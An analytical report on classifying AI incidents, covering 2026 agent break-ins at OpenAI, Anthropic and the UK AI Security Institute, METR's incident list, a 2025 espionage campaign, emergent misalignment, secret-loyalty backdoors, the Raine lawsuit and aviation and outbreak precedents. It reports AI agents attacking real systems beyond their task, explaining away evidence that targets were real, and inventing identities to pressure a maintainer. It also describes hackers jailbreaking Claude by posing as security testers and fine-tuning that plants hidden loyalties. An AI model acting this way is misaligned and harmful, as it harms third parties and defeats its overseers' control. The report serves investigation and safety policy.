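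The internal research model did check whether the internet was real, but it reached the wrong conclusion even though most of the evidence pointed to the right one. It later stopped on its own, which Anthropic took as an encouraging sign in July. In replays from the same point, however, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could no longer reach its target and tried to abort the task. It could not, and tried seven more times later in the run. Between attempts, it broke into other organisations' systems, which it described as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents. It was surely partly the fault of the test's design, which gave the model no way to stop.

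Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on. The best evidence that training matters is indirect. Anthropic deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that reward cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case. That version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

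### Whether the remedies changed with the diagnosis

In July, Anthropic mostly promised better containment: checks on internet access before a test, live monitoring, closer supervision of outside partners and clearer instructions about which systems were in scope. It also said it would train models further on the kind of conduct Mythos 5 had shown.

By the end of August, Anthropic was asking its partners to confirm that every task had a solution. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the description false. In September, Anthropic added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness to the checks it runs before releasing a model, and it renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that encourage misaligned conduct.

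So the new diagnosis added remedies without removing any. Some of the work on training did not result from that diagnosis. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks in April, three months before it knew of the incidents, and had flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating.

Anthropic still believed in September that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. Both diagnoses can be true, because the misconfiguration gave the models access to real systems and the models' own dispositions affected what they did there. The July post mistakenly treated the two as alternatives, and a scheme that allows only one label per event encourages that mistake.

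### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a difficult hacking exercise that the institute gave seven models on a simulated network. The institute deliberately let them use the internet, as a capable human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

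In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. This poses a small problem for the categories, because their definitions all refer to harm, so anyone using them has to decide whether a failed attack counts.

AISI names four contributing factors. The agents were persistent. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. The agents had open internet access, with no monitoring designed for the test. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

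Impossible tasks, the second factor, probably make such conduct more likely, but agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Those runs are also useful evidence about the Hugging Face case.

Mythos 5 tried to get malicious software onto other people's computers both in AISI's test and in one of Anthropic's incidents. In Anthropic's case it had internet access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. AISI had allowed access deliberately, which was common practice among evaluators, and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. A scheme that sorted the human contribution by intent would separate these two cases, even though tighter control of the network would help in both.

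In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that its targets were real, and called its evidence so far mixed. Anthropic's experiments with the same model give some reason to doubt that the agent innocently misunderstood, but they concerned a different incident.

Anthropic also ran simulations that drew on its own incidents and AISI's. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. It is hard to say whether a model that attacks only what it correctly believes to be a simulation is misaligned.

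### Forty-four earlier incidents

AI agents had exceeded their instructions before. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, most of which METR collected for a report covering February and March 2026. Of the 44, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR included only cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Nearly all of them would therefore count as misalignment, so that label would not show how they differ. METR instead scores each incident on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The levels on both scales depend on how much oversight somebody would have needed to catch or stop the agent.

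Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. The list can't show how common such conduct is, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise depended on what companies chose to publish. Of the 44 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's documents, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

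### Which causes fit which category

If each event can have only one label, misalignment is the best choice for the Hugging Face attack, the Mythos 5 incident and AISI's case. The causes are more mixed, so the table shows a category for each cause separately.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Misuse | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded exploiting the environment | OpenAI | No | Yes | No |
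| Agents wrote that an attack was out of scope and carried on | OpenAI | No | Yes | No |
| A model explained away evidence that its targets were real | Anthropic | No | Yes | No |
| Agents encouraged and helped each other | OpenAI, AISI | No | Partly | No |
| A model took a real company for a permitted target | Anthropic | No | Partly | Partly |
| Agents expected a check that did not exist | OpenAI | No | No | Yes |
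| Tasks had no permitted solution, or seemed to have none | All three | No | No | Only if human error counts |
| Staff misconfigured the network and gave the model false information | Anthropic | No | No | Only if human error counts |
| Staff saw warnings and let testing continue | OpenAI | No | No | Only if human error counts |
| A model had no way to abandon its task | Anthropic | No | No | Only if human error counts |
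| All agents shared one login | OpenAI | No | No | No |
| Staff allowed internet access on purpose | AISI | No | No | No |
| Staff switched off safeguards on purpose | All three | No | No | No |

The last seven causes fit none of Shah and colleagues' categories, because their definition of a mistake covers only the AI system's mistakes, and these causes are things that people did or failed to do. The blogger thezvi suggests widening "mistakes" to include human ones, which would cover four of the seven. The other three are harder to place. The people responsible did what they meant to do and had sensible reasons, such as measuring what a model can really do. James Reason would call these decisions latent conditions. The missed warnings are closer to negligence, because by late June OpenAI staff had seen agents communicate and reach the internet.

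The misuse column is empty because nobody wanted the harm. Even so, defences against misuse would probably have helped. Anthropic found that its usual filters against hacking with Claude would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its equivalent systems would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Neither company could leave the filters on, because a test of hacking ability would trigger them constantly. But a company that assigned these incidents only to an alignment team might overlook a safeguard it already had.

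Most of the causes that fit no category were also the easiest to identify, since anyone with the staff records and the test's settings could establish them. Most of these could be fixed within weeks. The causes classed as misalignment are much less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the training, and Anthropic found no root cause.

### What an investigation would need

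The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations and could run the models involved and analyse the training data.

METR's work on the Hugging Face incident fell well short of this. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the conduct arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. METR could therefore establish that the agents had knowingly exceeded their task, but not why they were disposed to do so. The first finding is enough to choose a category. Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for its own incidents, giving METR at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the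 incidents, and access to employees who may share confidential information.

METR's president argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. The hearing took place a day after a legal group sued OpenAI over the attack, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

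Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry investigate near misses as well as accidents. OpenAI had a near miss on 12 May, when an agent that could not finish its task left a note on a shared server. Nobody had been harmed, so there was nothing yet to label as misuse, misalignment or accident. But an investigator who asked how the note got there could have found, two months before the attack, the impossible task, the shared login and the start of the message board.

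## Cases where a user's misuse and a model's failure combine

None of the causes of the 2026 break-ins counted as misuse, because nobody wanted the harm. Other cases begin with a person who does want harm, or whom the developer accuses of misusing its product, and then the model also fails.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a handful of them.

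The hackers chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small technical jobs for copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

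Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Each small job also looked legitimate by itself.

The campaign was plainly misuse. Whether it was also misalignment depends on what the model "knew", the third question behind the table of eight combinations. If no copy of Claude saw more than a harmless-looking fragment, the campaign was misuse alone. But some of the jobs were odd for a defensive test. Against one target, Claude created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the contents of a database and sorted them by their value as intelligence. A real tester might create such an account to show that it could be done, but would have little reason to sort a client's data by its intelligence value.

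The question stays open because Anthropic's report includes none of the model's reasoning and no replays of the kind the company ran after the 2026 break-ins. The hackers' lie was also harder to detect than the false statement in those later tests. A server's responses can give a model evidence that the server is real, but they seldom show whether its owner has agreed to a test. In that respect the deceived model resembles the one that told a joke at a funeral.

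Claude also made errors that helped the victims. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the hackers had to check everything it told them. Shah and colleagues' categories don't cover failures that reduce harm. If a bank had hired honest security testers who used Claude in the same way, the same false findings would have wasted the bank's money and would count as a mistake or as misalignment.

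### Training that spoils a model more widely than anyone meant

The hackers left Claude itself unchanged, but a person can also alter a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). This can affect its behavior in situations very different from those examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Yet the fine-tuned model's answers to open-ended questions on other subjects sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions chosen by the researchers, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Because the researchers chose those questions,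 the 20% figure is not an average over everything the model might say.

In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers had the same purpose both times, but the purpose written into the training examples had changed, so the assistant's answers looked like honest help instead of sabotage.

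Follow-up work suggests that the effect is fairly general. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had a similar effect on several families of models. It also notes that an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A developer who tests only refusals could therefore miss that the model's behaviour has got worse elsewhere. This differs from the 2025 case, in which hackers got a generally well-behaved model past its refusals.

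Suppose a company buys a batch of programming examples from a contractor and fine-tunes its assistant on them without checking them for security flaws. The assistant later gives a customer dangerous advice about medicines. Under Shah and colleagues' definition this is misalignment, because the cause lies in training that the company would not have endorsed, but that label leaves out the company's failure to check the examples.

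Now suppose the contractor planted the flaws on purpose, to break into software the assistant would help write. If the assistant writes a flawed program and the contractor exploits the flaw, the event is both misuse and misalignment. But if the assistant also gives someone bad medical advice, that looks like misalignment alone, even though the same sabotage caused it, because the contractor never intended the advice and may not know about it.

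An investigator could not tell by examining the model whether a company had been careless or sabotaged, because the same training examples would produce the same model either way. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. Those traces might reveal what kind of data was used, but the investigator would need contracts, emails and interviews to find out who chose it and why.

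Whether the company was careless also depends on when it trained the model. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, few developers would have expected training on flawed code to affect medical advice. A developer who ignores the danger today has less excuse, although the effects are still hard to predict in detail. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the fine-tuned model's scores on individual questions from the original model's activations. If this holds up, developers may eventually be able to look for the worst effects in advance.

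### Misuse as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes how he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it over several months. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods.

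Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", citing the model's humanlike mannerisms, its tendency to flatter and a memory that stored intimate details. They also allege that OpenAI's executives knew these features would endanger minors without safeguards, and launched the model anyway.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it said that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It added that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said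 in the filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors for several years before using it.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The courts have not settled the dispute. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by December. A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI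 calls it "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The stricter rules for products would not apply to a service.

"Misuse" means something different in OpenAI's answer than in AI safety. In a product case, misuse is use that the maker did not intend or allow, whether or not the user means harm. One could stretch the AI-safety definition to cover a person who seeks help with suicide, but that person would then be both the adversary and the victim. Banning the account might stop the conversation without making the person safer.

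OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, which brings in the human-factors sense of misuse, over-reliance. A database that recorded "misuse" as the cause of the death, based on OpenAI's answer, would lose these distinctions and present one side's case as fact.

The model's part is just as hard to label. If the parents are right that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed", its conduct was not misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the developer endorsed the reasons for it. The fault would be recklessness by executives who knew of a danger and accepted it. But the parents also say in their complaint that OpenAI designed its published rules for its models to prevent this very harm. A model that broke those rules to keep a user talking would be misaligned. The label depends on whether we infer OpenAI's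 intent from its published rules or from the design the parents allege, which they argue conflicted with those rules.

### What a maker should expect

Foreseeable misuse is wrong or harmful use that a maker could have expected and should therefore design against. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. A chair's maker does not intend this and may print a warning against it, but knows it happens and can make the chair strong enough. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

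The five kinds of use in OpenAI's answer are not equivalent. A use is unauthorised if it breaks the terms of use, unintended if the maker did not plan for it, and unforeseeable if a sensible maker would not have expected it. Standing on the chair is unintended, and unauthorised if a printed warning forbids it, but it is foreseeable.

OpenAI's own evidence makes "unforeseeable" the hardest of the five to defend. A company that forbids users to ask for advice about self-harm presumably foresaw that some would. ChatGPT's 100 or more suggestions that Adam seek help also indicate that it could detect the danger in his messages.

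However, OpenAI can fairly reply that a ban and a referral to help are precautions, and that a company that foresees a danger and takes reasonable precautions has done what can be expected of it when misuse is foreseeable. It can also argue that no precaution would have prevented this death. The dispute is then about whether the safeguards were good enough and whether better ones would have made a difference, which is more useful to argue about than whether Adam broke the terms of use.

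*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises the parents' argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A court can apply this test without deciding what the developer wanted or what the model "knew".

A developer can foresee a kind of misuse without foreseeing a particular act. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be true, but a chatbot with a vast number of users will probably have a few who are planning violence. Its developer can take precautions without knowing who they are, just as a pharmacist can put a childproof cap on every bottle of pills without knowing which customer's child will try to open one.

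A maker can also foresee more as cases accumulate. One of the newer plaintiffs in San Francisco is the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, about eight months after the Raines sued. OpenAI would find it harder to claim that it could not have expected a similar conversation by then than before Adam's death.

When misuse is foreseeable, the user and the maker can both be at fault. A suit from April 2026 would be a clearer example than *Raine*, if its allegations are true. A woman says that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). On her account, the man misused the system in the ordinary AI-safety sense, because he used it to hurt somebody, and the model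 also failed him by feeding his delusions. Labelling the case "misuse" would be accurate, but it would give OpenAI no reason to examine why the model agreed with him.

### Models with a secret loyalty

In the stalking case, the model allegedly served its user too readily, but a model can also appear to serve its user while being secretly loyal to another person or group, its principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026) point out in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a secretly loyal model can be more flexible than a standard backdoor because it can respond to many situations and choose among many ways to help its principal. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who argue that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions could make a coup easier.

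Lamerton and Roger built simple examples by fine-tuning three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted a different politician. Auditors who could only converse with the models rarely detected it.

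Calling such a model simply misaligned would be odd, since it does what the politician wants. A model is misaligned with someone, just as a person is taller than someone. A user whom the model pushes towards violence would call it misaligned, but the politician would not if he had ordered the training. Whether the developer would call it misaligned depends on who carried out the training, as with the two identical backdoors.

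A model can be loyal to one party without being at fault. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training AI agents to protect their principal's information from an opponent who tries to extract it, while still completing the principal's task. The opponent might prefer a more talkative agent but has no right to expect one. The secretly loyal model is different because its user has been deceived into expecting it to be on their side.

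The table below shows whose interests or wishes the model served in each case.

| Case | The developer's? | The user's? | Anyone else's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the espionage campaign | No | Yes, apart from the invented results | Not the victims' |
| A model that a careless company trained on insecure code | No | No | Nobody's |
| ChatGPT in *Raine*, as the parents allege | Yes, by keeping users engaged | No | Not the family's |
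| A model that an outsider made loyal to a politician | No | No | The politician's |
| A model that its developer made loyal to a politician | Yes | No | The politician's |
| An agent that guards its user's information | Yes | Yes | Not the opponent's |

One could try to make the label consistent by always judging misalignment against the same party's wishes, but each choice of party has a drawback. Judging against the developer's wishes, as Shah and colleagues propose, would miss cases where the developer deceives its users. Judging against the user's wishes would remove the overlap with misuse, because a model that knowingly helps an attacker would count as aligned. But in the espionage campaign, that standard would count Claude's invented passwords as misaligned but not its break-ins.

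Judging alignment by the public's interests would cover both the disloyal developer and the reckless one. But every model that knowingly helps a criminal would also count as misaligned, so the overlap with misuse would remain. People would also disagree about what the public's interests are, especially where the secret principal is a politician many of them support.

An incident record can avoid choosing between misuse and misalignment by naming the parties. If it describes a model as "misaligned with its users and loyal to a politician" rather than just "misaligned", an investigator knows to warn the users and look into whether the politician was involved.

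## What accident and outbreak investigations gained from categories of intent

Investigators of plane crashes, road deaths and epidemics decided whether harm was deliberate long before AI companies had to. Their cases show what happened after someone chose a category, and in two of them the first choice was wrong.

A category of intent has three uses. It can determine who investigates, because police handle suspected crimes and engineers handle suspected malfunctions. It can determine who is blamed and how severely, because the law punishes murder more heavily than carelessness. And it can guide what people change afterwards, such as a door, a rule or a medical check. The same category may serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

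### How aviation separates safety from blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air crashes. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010), an appendix to the treaty on civil aviation, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The current edition, *Annex 13* (2024), keeps that objective.

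Courts may still assign blame, but they are supposed to do so separately from the safety investigation. ICAO added a provision recommending this separation in 1994. Its secretariat proposed making the recommendation a Standard in *Independence of the Investigation* (2008). Countries must either follow a Standard or formally tell ICAO that they don't. In 2010, ICAO strengthened the provision and added another to stop judicial inquiries from impeding safety investigations.

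Under Annex 13's unusual definition of "accident", a death on board does not count if it was self-inflicted or inflicted by another person, as when one passenger stabs another. But serious damage to the aircraft also makes an event an accident, even if the damage was deliberate, so the definition includes a crash that a pilot causes on purpose. Safety investigators therefore keep their role even when the crash was a crime.

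Intent also affects whom air accident investigators must notify. Since the 1970s, they have had to inform the security authorities if they learn of or suspect an act of "unlawful interference". ICAO's *Informs acts of unlawful interference*, a set of training slides, lists examples such as hijacking, bringing a weapon on board and using an aircraft to kill people. According to the slides, the act need not have caused the crash. In an exercise set in a fictional country, the lead investigator has an hour to assess the suspicion, and a letter must reach the security authority within about three hours. The safety investigators then continue their work alongside any judicial inquiry and publish a final report.

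The category therefore adds a second investigator without removing the first. If the suspicion is wrong, the police waste some time. Physicians who read identical facts often disagree about whether a death was suicide or an accident, so it makes sense that the procedure doesn't require anyone to decide early.

### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. Because the crash occurred in international waters, Egypt, where the plane was registered, was responsible for the investigation. Egypt delegated it to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation assisted.

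The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) reconstructs the last minutes mainly from the flight recorders. The captain went to the toilet and left a relief first officer alone in the cockpit. Less than 90 seconds later, the first officer disconnected the autopilot, reduced the engines to idle and put the plane into a dive. When the captain returned and tried to pull up, the first officer kept pushing the nose down and shut off the engines.

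The NTSB examined four possible failures of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. None matched the recorded data, and the pilots could have recovered from any of them. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the relief first officer's use of the controls, but added that "the reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined."

This distinguished what the first officer did from what he intended, and the evidence about his intentions was easy to misread. He had quietly repeated an Arabic phrase eleven times. Translators first gave it as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which could sound like a farewell, and later changed it to "I rely on God". Egyptian officials explained that people in Egypt often use the phrase when asking for help with everyday tasks. The NTSB put more weight on how calm he sounded, and on the fact that he neither called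 for help nor answered when the captain asked what was happening.

Egypt rejected the finding. In the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident*, investigators insist that the first officer did not deliberately dive the plane, and cite a psychiatrist's evaluation. They point to sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the right elevator's controls, but concede that they could not reach a definitive conclusion about a mechanical cause. They also suggest that the first officer might have been avoiding an unidentified object, and complain that the NTSB did not treat them as equal partners, so that they often learned its views from the press. The aviation journalist David Learmount observed in 2002 that the two sides' interpretations agreed only on the plane's flight path.

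The NTSB had the better evidence about who moved the controls. For instance, the throttles moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system could have moved them. But Egypt spent much of its report arguing against a "deliberate act theory" that the NTSB had not formally adopted. The NTSB was right, on the evidence, to leave the motive open, but this did not prevent a quarrel about blame, because even saying that the pilot had put the plane into a dive sounded like an accusation.

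It also limited what anyone could learn from the crash. The NTSB had asked US regulators in 2000 to require video recorders in cockpits, and noted that one might have helped in this case. A video could have shown whether a person or a fault moved the controls, but probably not why the pilot acted. Without a finding about the pilot's reasons, the crash was a weak basis for changing how airlines look after pilots' mental health.

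### Germanwings 9525

Fifteen years later, investigators had a much clearer record of a similar crash. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings plane flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's air safety investigators, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had deliberately crashed the plane to kill himself. Their report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), still uses the word "accident" in its title, in line with Annex 13.

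The investigators recovered the cockpit voice recorder on the day of the crash. After extracting the recording, they recognised that the crash was probably an act of unlawful interference. European law required them to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities immediately, but allowed them to continue their own inquiry, which they did.

The co-pilot had waited until the captain left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. During the descent, which lasted about ten minutes, air traffic controllers called repeatedly, and the recorder picked up calls from the cabin and violent blows on the door. Nobody could get in because designers had built the door to withstand gunfire and forced entry.

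Regulators had made such doors compulsory after the attacks of 11 September 2001, assuming that any attacker would be outside the cockpit. They had considered what would happen if a pilot fell ill, but had not fully considered that a pilot might be the threat. The BEA wrote that a door cannot address a risk that could be present on both sides of it.

A category based on intent puts a hijacker and a suicidal pilot together, because both intend harm. But the defence against hijackers protected the suicidal pilot, because the pilot already had control of the plane. Controls on access to an AI model likewise do little against a disloyal developer.

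The BEA considered several ways to keep a pilot from being locked out of the cockpit, including fingerprint locks, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and moving the toilet to the cockpit side of the door. It recommended none of them because each would have weakened security or cost more for little benefit, and it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat. European regulators had already advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA agreed that this could help, but noted that pilots had crashed planes deliberately even with another pilot present, and that an extra person might also be a security risk.

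Instead, its eleven recommendations concerned medical care, money and confidentiality. The co-pilot had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and regulators had let him fly on condition that it did not return. He fell ill again in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities. He probably feared losing his licence, and if he did, his insurance would have paid him only about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost. German rules gave doctors little guidance on when public safety outweighed a patient's privacy.

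The BEA recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, more support from fellow pilots, measures to reduce the financial loss to pilots who lose their licence, and clearer rules for doctors. It asked authorities to adopt the recommendations together, because adopting only some of them might be counterproductive. For example, stricter medical checks without financial support could give a sick pilot more reason to hide the illness.

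Investigators had to recognise that the crash was deliberate to reach these remedies, since otherwise engineers would have spent months looking for a fault in the autopilot. But classifying the crash as deliberate was not enough to identify them. The usual response to a deliberate crime is to threaten punishment, which has little effect on someone who plans to die. The BEA found its remedies by asking why the system had let a sick man fly, the kind of question investigators also ask after an honest error.

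### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Nobody seriously suggested that anyone intended the death.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and left the response to the operator. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, looked up about one second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

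The NTSB distinguishes a probable cause from contributing factors. Its findings and recommendations fall on quite different parties.

| Party | Role in the NTSB's statement of cause | What the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Probable cause: she failed to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her | Nothing |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and too little protection against their complacency | Finish putting in place a formal system for managing safety |
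| The pedestrian | Contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Nothing |
| Arizona | Contributed through its transport department's insufficient oversight of testing | Make companies apply to run tests, with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts review the plans |
| The federal road safety regulator | None | Require companies to submit safety assessments of their tests, and evaluate them |
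| The association of state vehicle agencies | None | Tell other states about the crash and encourage them to require similar applications |

The operator comes first in the explanation of the crash but receives no recommendation. This is reasonable, because explaining a crash is different from preventing the next one. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also found that people who supervise automation typically have long spells of inattention, so another operator might well have done the same. A company can plan for such inattention, but Uber had not done so adequately.

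Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Uber's engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The NTSB blamed an inadequate "safety culture" for Uber's failings, and this pressure may help explain how that culture arose.

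The criminal case had a narrower outcome. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, as the NTSB prepared to decide on the probable cause, another county's prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the operator (Insurance Journal, 2019). A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

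So the only person convicted was the one to whom the NTSB had made no recommendations. The two institutions could both be right, because prosecutors had to prove that a particular person or company had committed a crime, while the NTSB was looking for changes that would prevent future crashes. US law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. But someone who compiled statistics from court records would conclude that the problem was a careless employee, and would miss every party that the NTSB wanted to change.

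The three AI categories would have contributed little here. Most definitions class the crash as an accident, a label that does not distinguish the operator's carelessness from Uber's or the state's. A court assigning blame needs to know how careless each party was, while the NTSB needed to know which parties could have made another crash less likely.

### The salad bars of Oregon

Public health officials face a harder problem than crash investigators because an outbreak leaves nothing like a cockpit recording. In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, contracted salmonella after eating or working at local restaurants. Thomas Török and colleagues described the investigation in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1997.

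Salad bars seemed the obvious source, since eight of the ten affected restaurants had one, compared with three of the town's other 28. But the contaminated foods differed from one restaurant to the next, and investigators could find no supplier, ingredient or water source common to all ten.

Health officials at first blamed the outbreak on food handlers' poor hygiene. Some workers had been infected and may have spread the illness, and some restaurants had not kept their salad bars cold enough. Investigators considered sabotage but set it aside because nobody had claimed responsibility, they could see no motive, and there was very little precedent. This was a reasonable first judgement, because outbreaks are almost never deliberate.

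This time, members of a religious commune led by Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had deliberately contaminated the salad bars. They hoped to win a county election that November by making other voters too ill to vote, and were apparently testing the method. A congressman from Oregon, James Weaver, publicly accused the commune in February 1985. But the decisive change came that September, when Rajneesh himself accused some of his former aides of serious crimes. Investigators searched the commune and found salmonella in its laboratory that they could not distinguish from the outbreak strain. Two of the commune's leaders pleaded guilty in 1986.

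The wrong label delayed an effective criminal investigation by about a year and left restaurant workers under suspicion. During that year, several members of the commune plotted to murder the chief federal prosecutor in Oregon but never carried it out. An earlier investigation of the poisonings might have uncovered the group.

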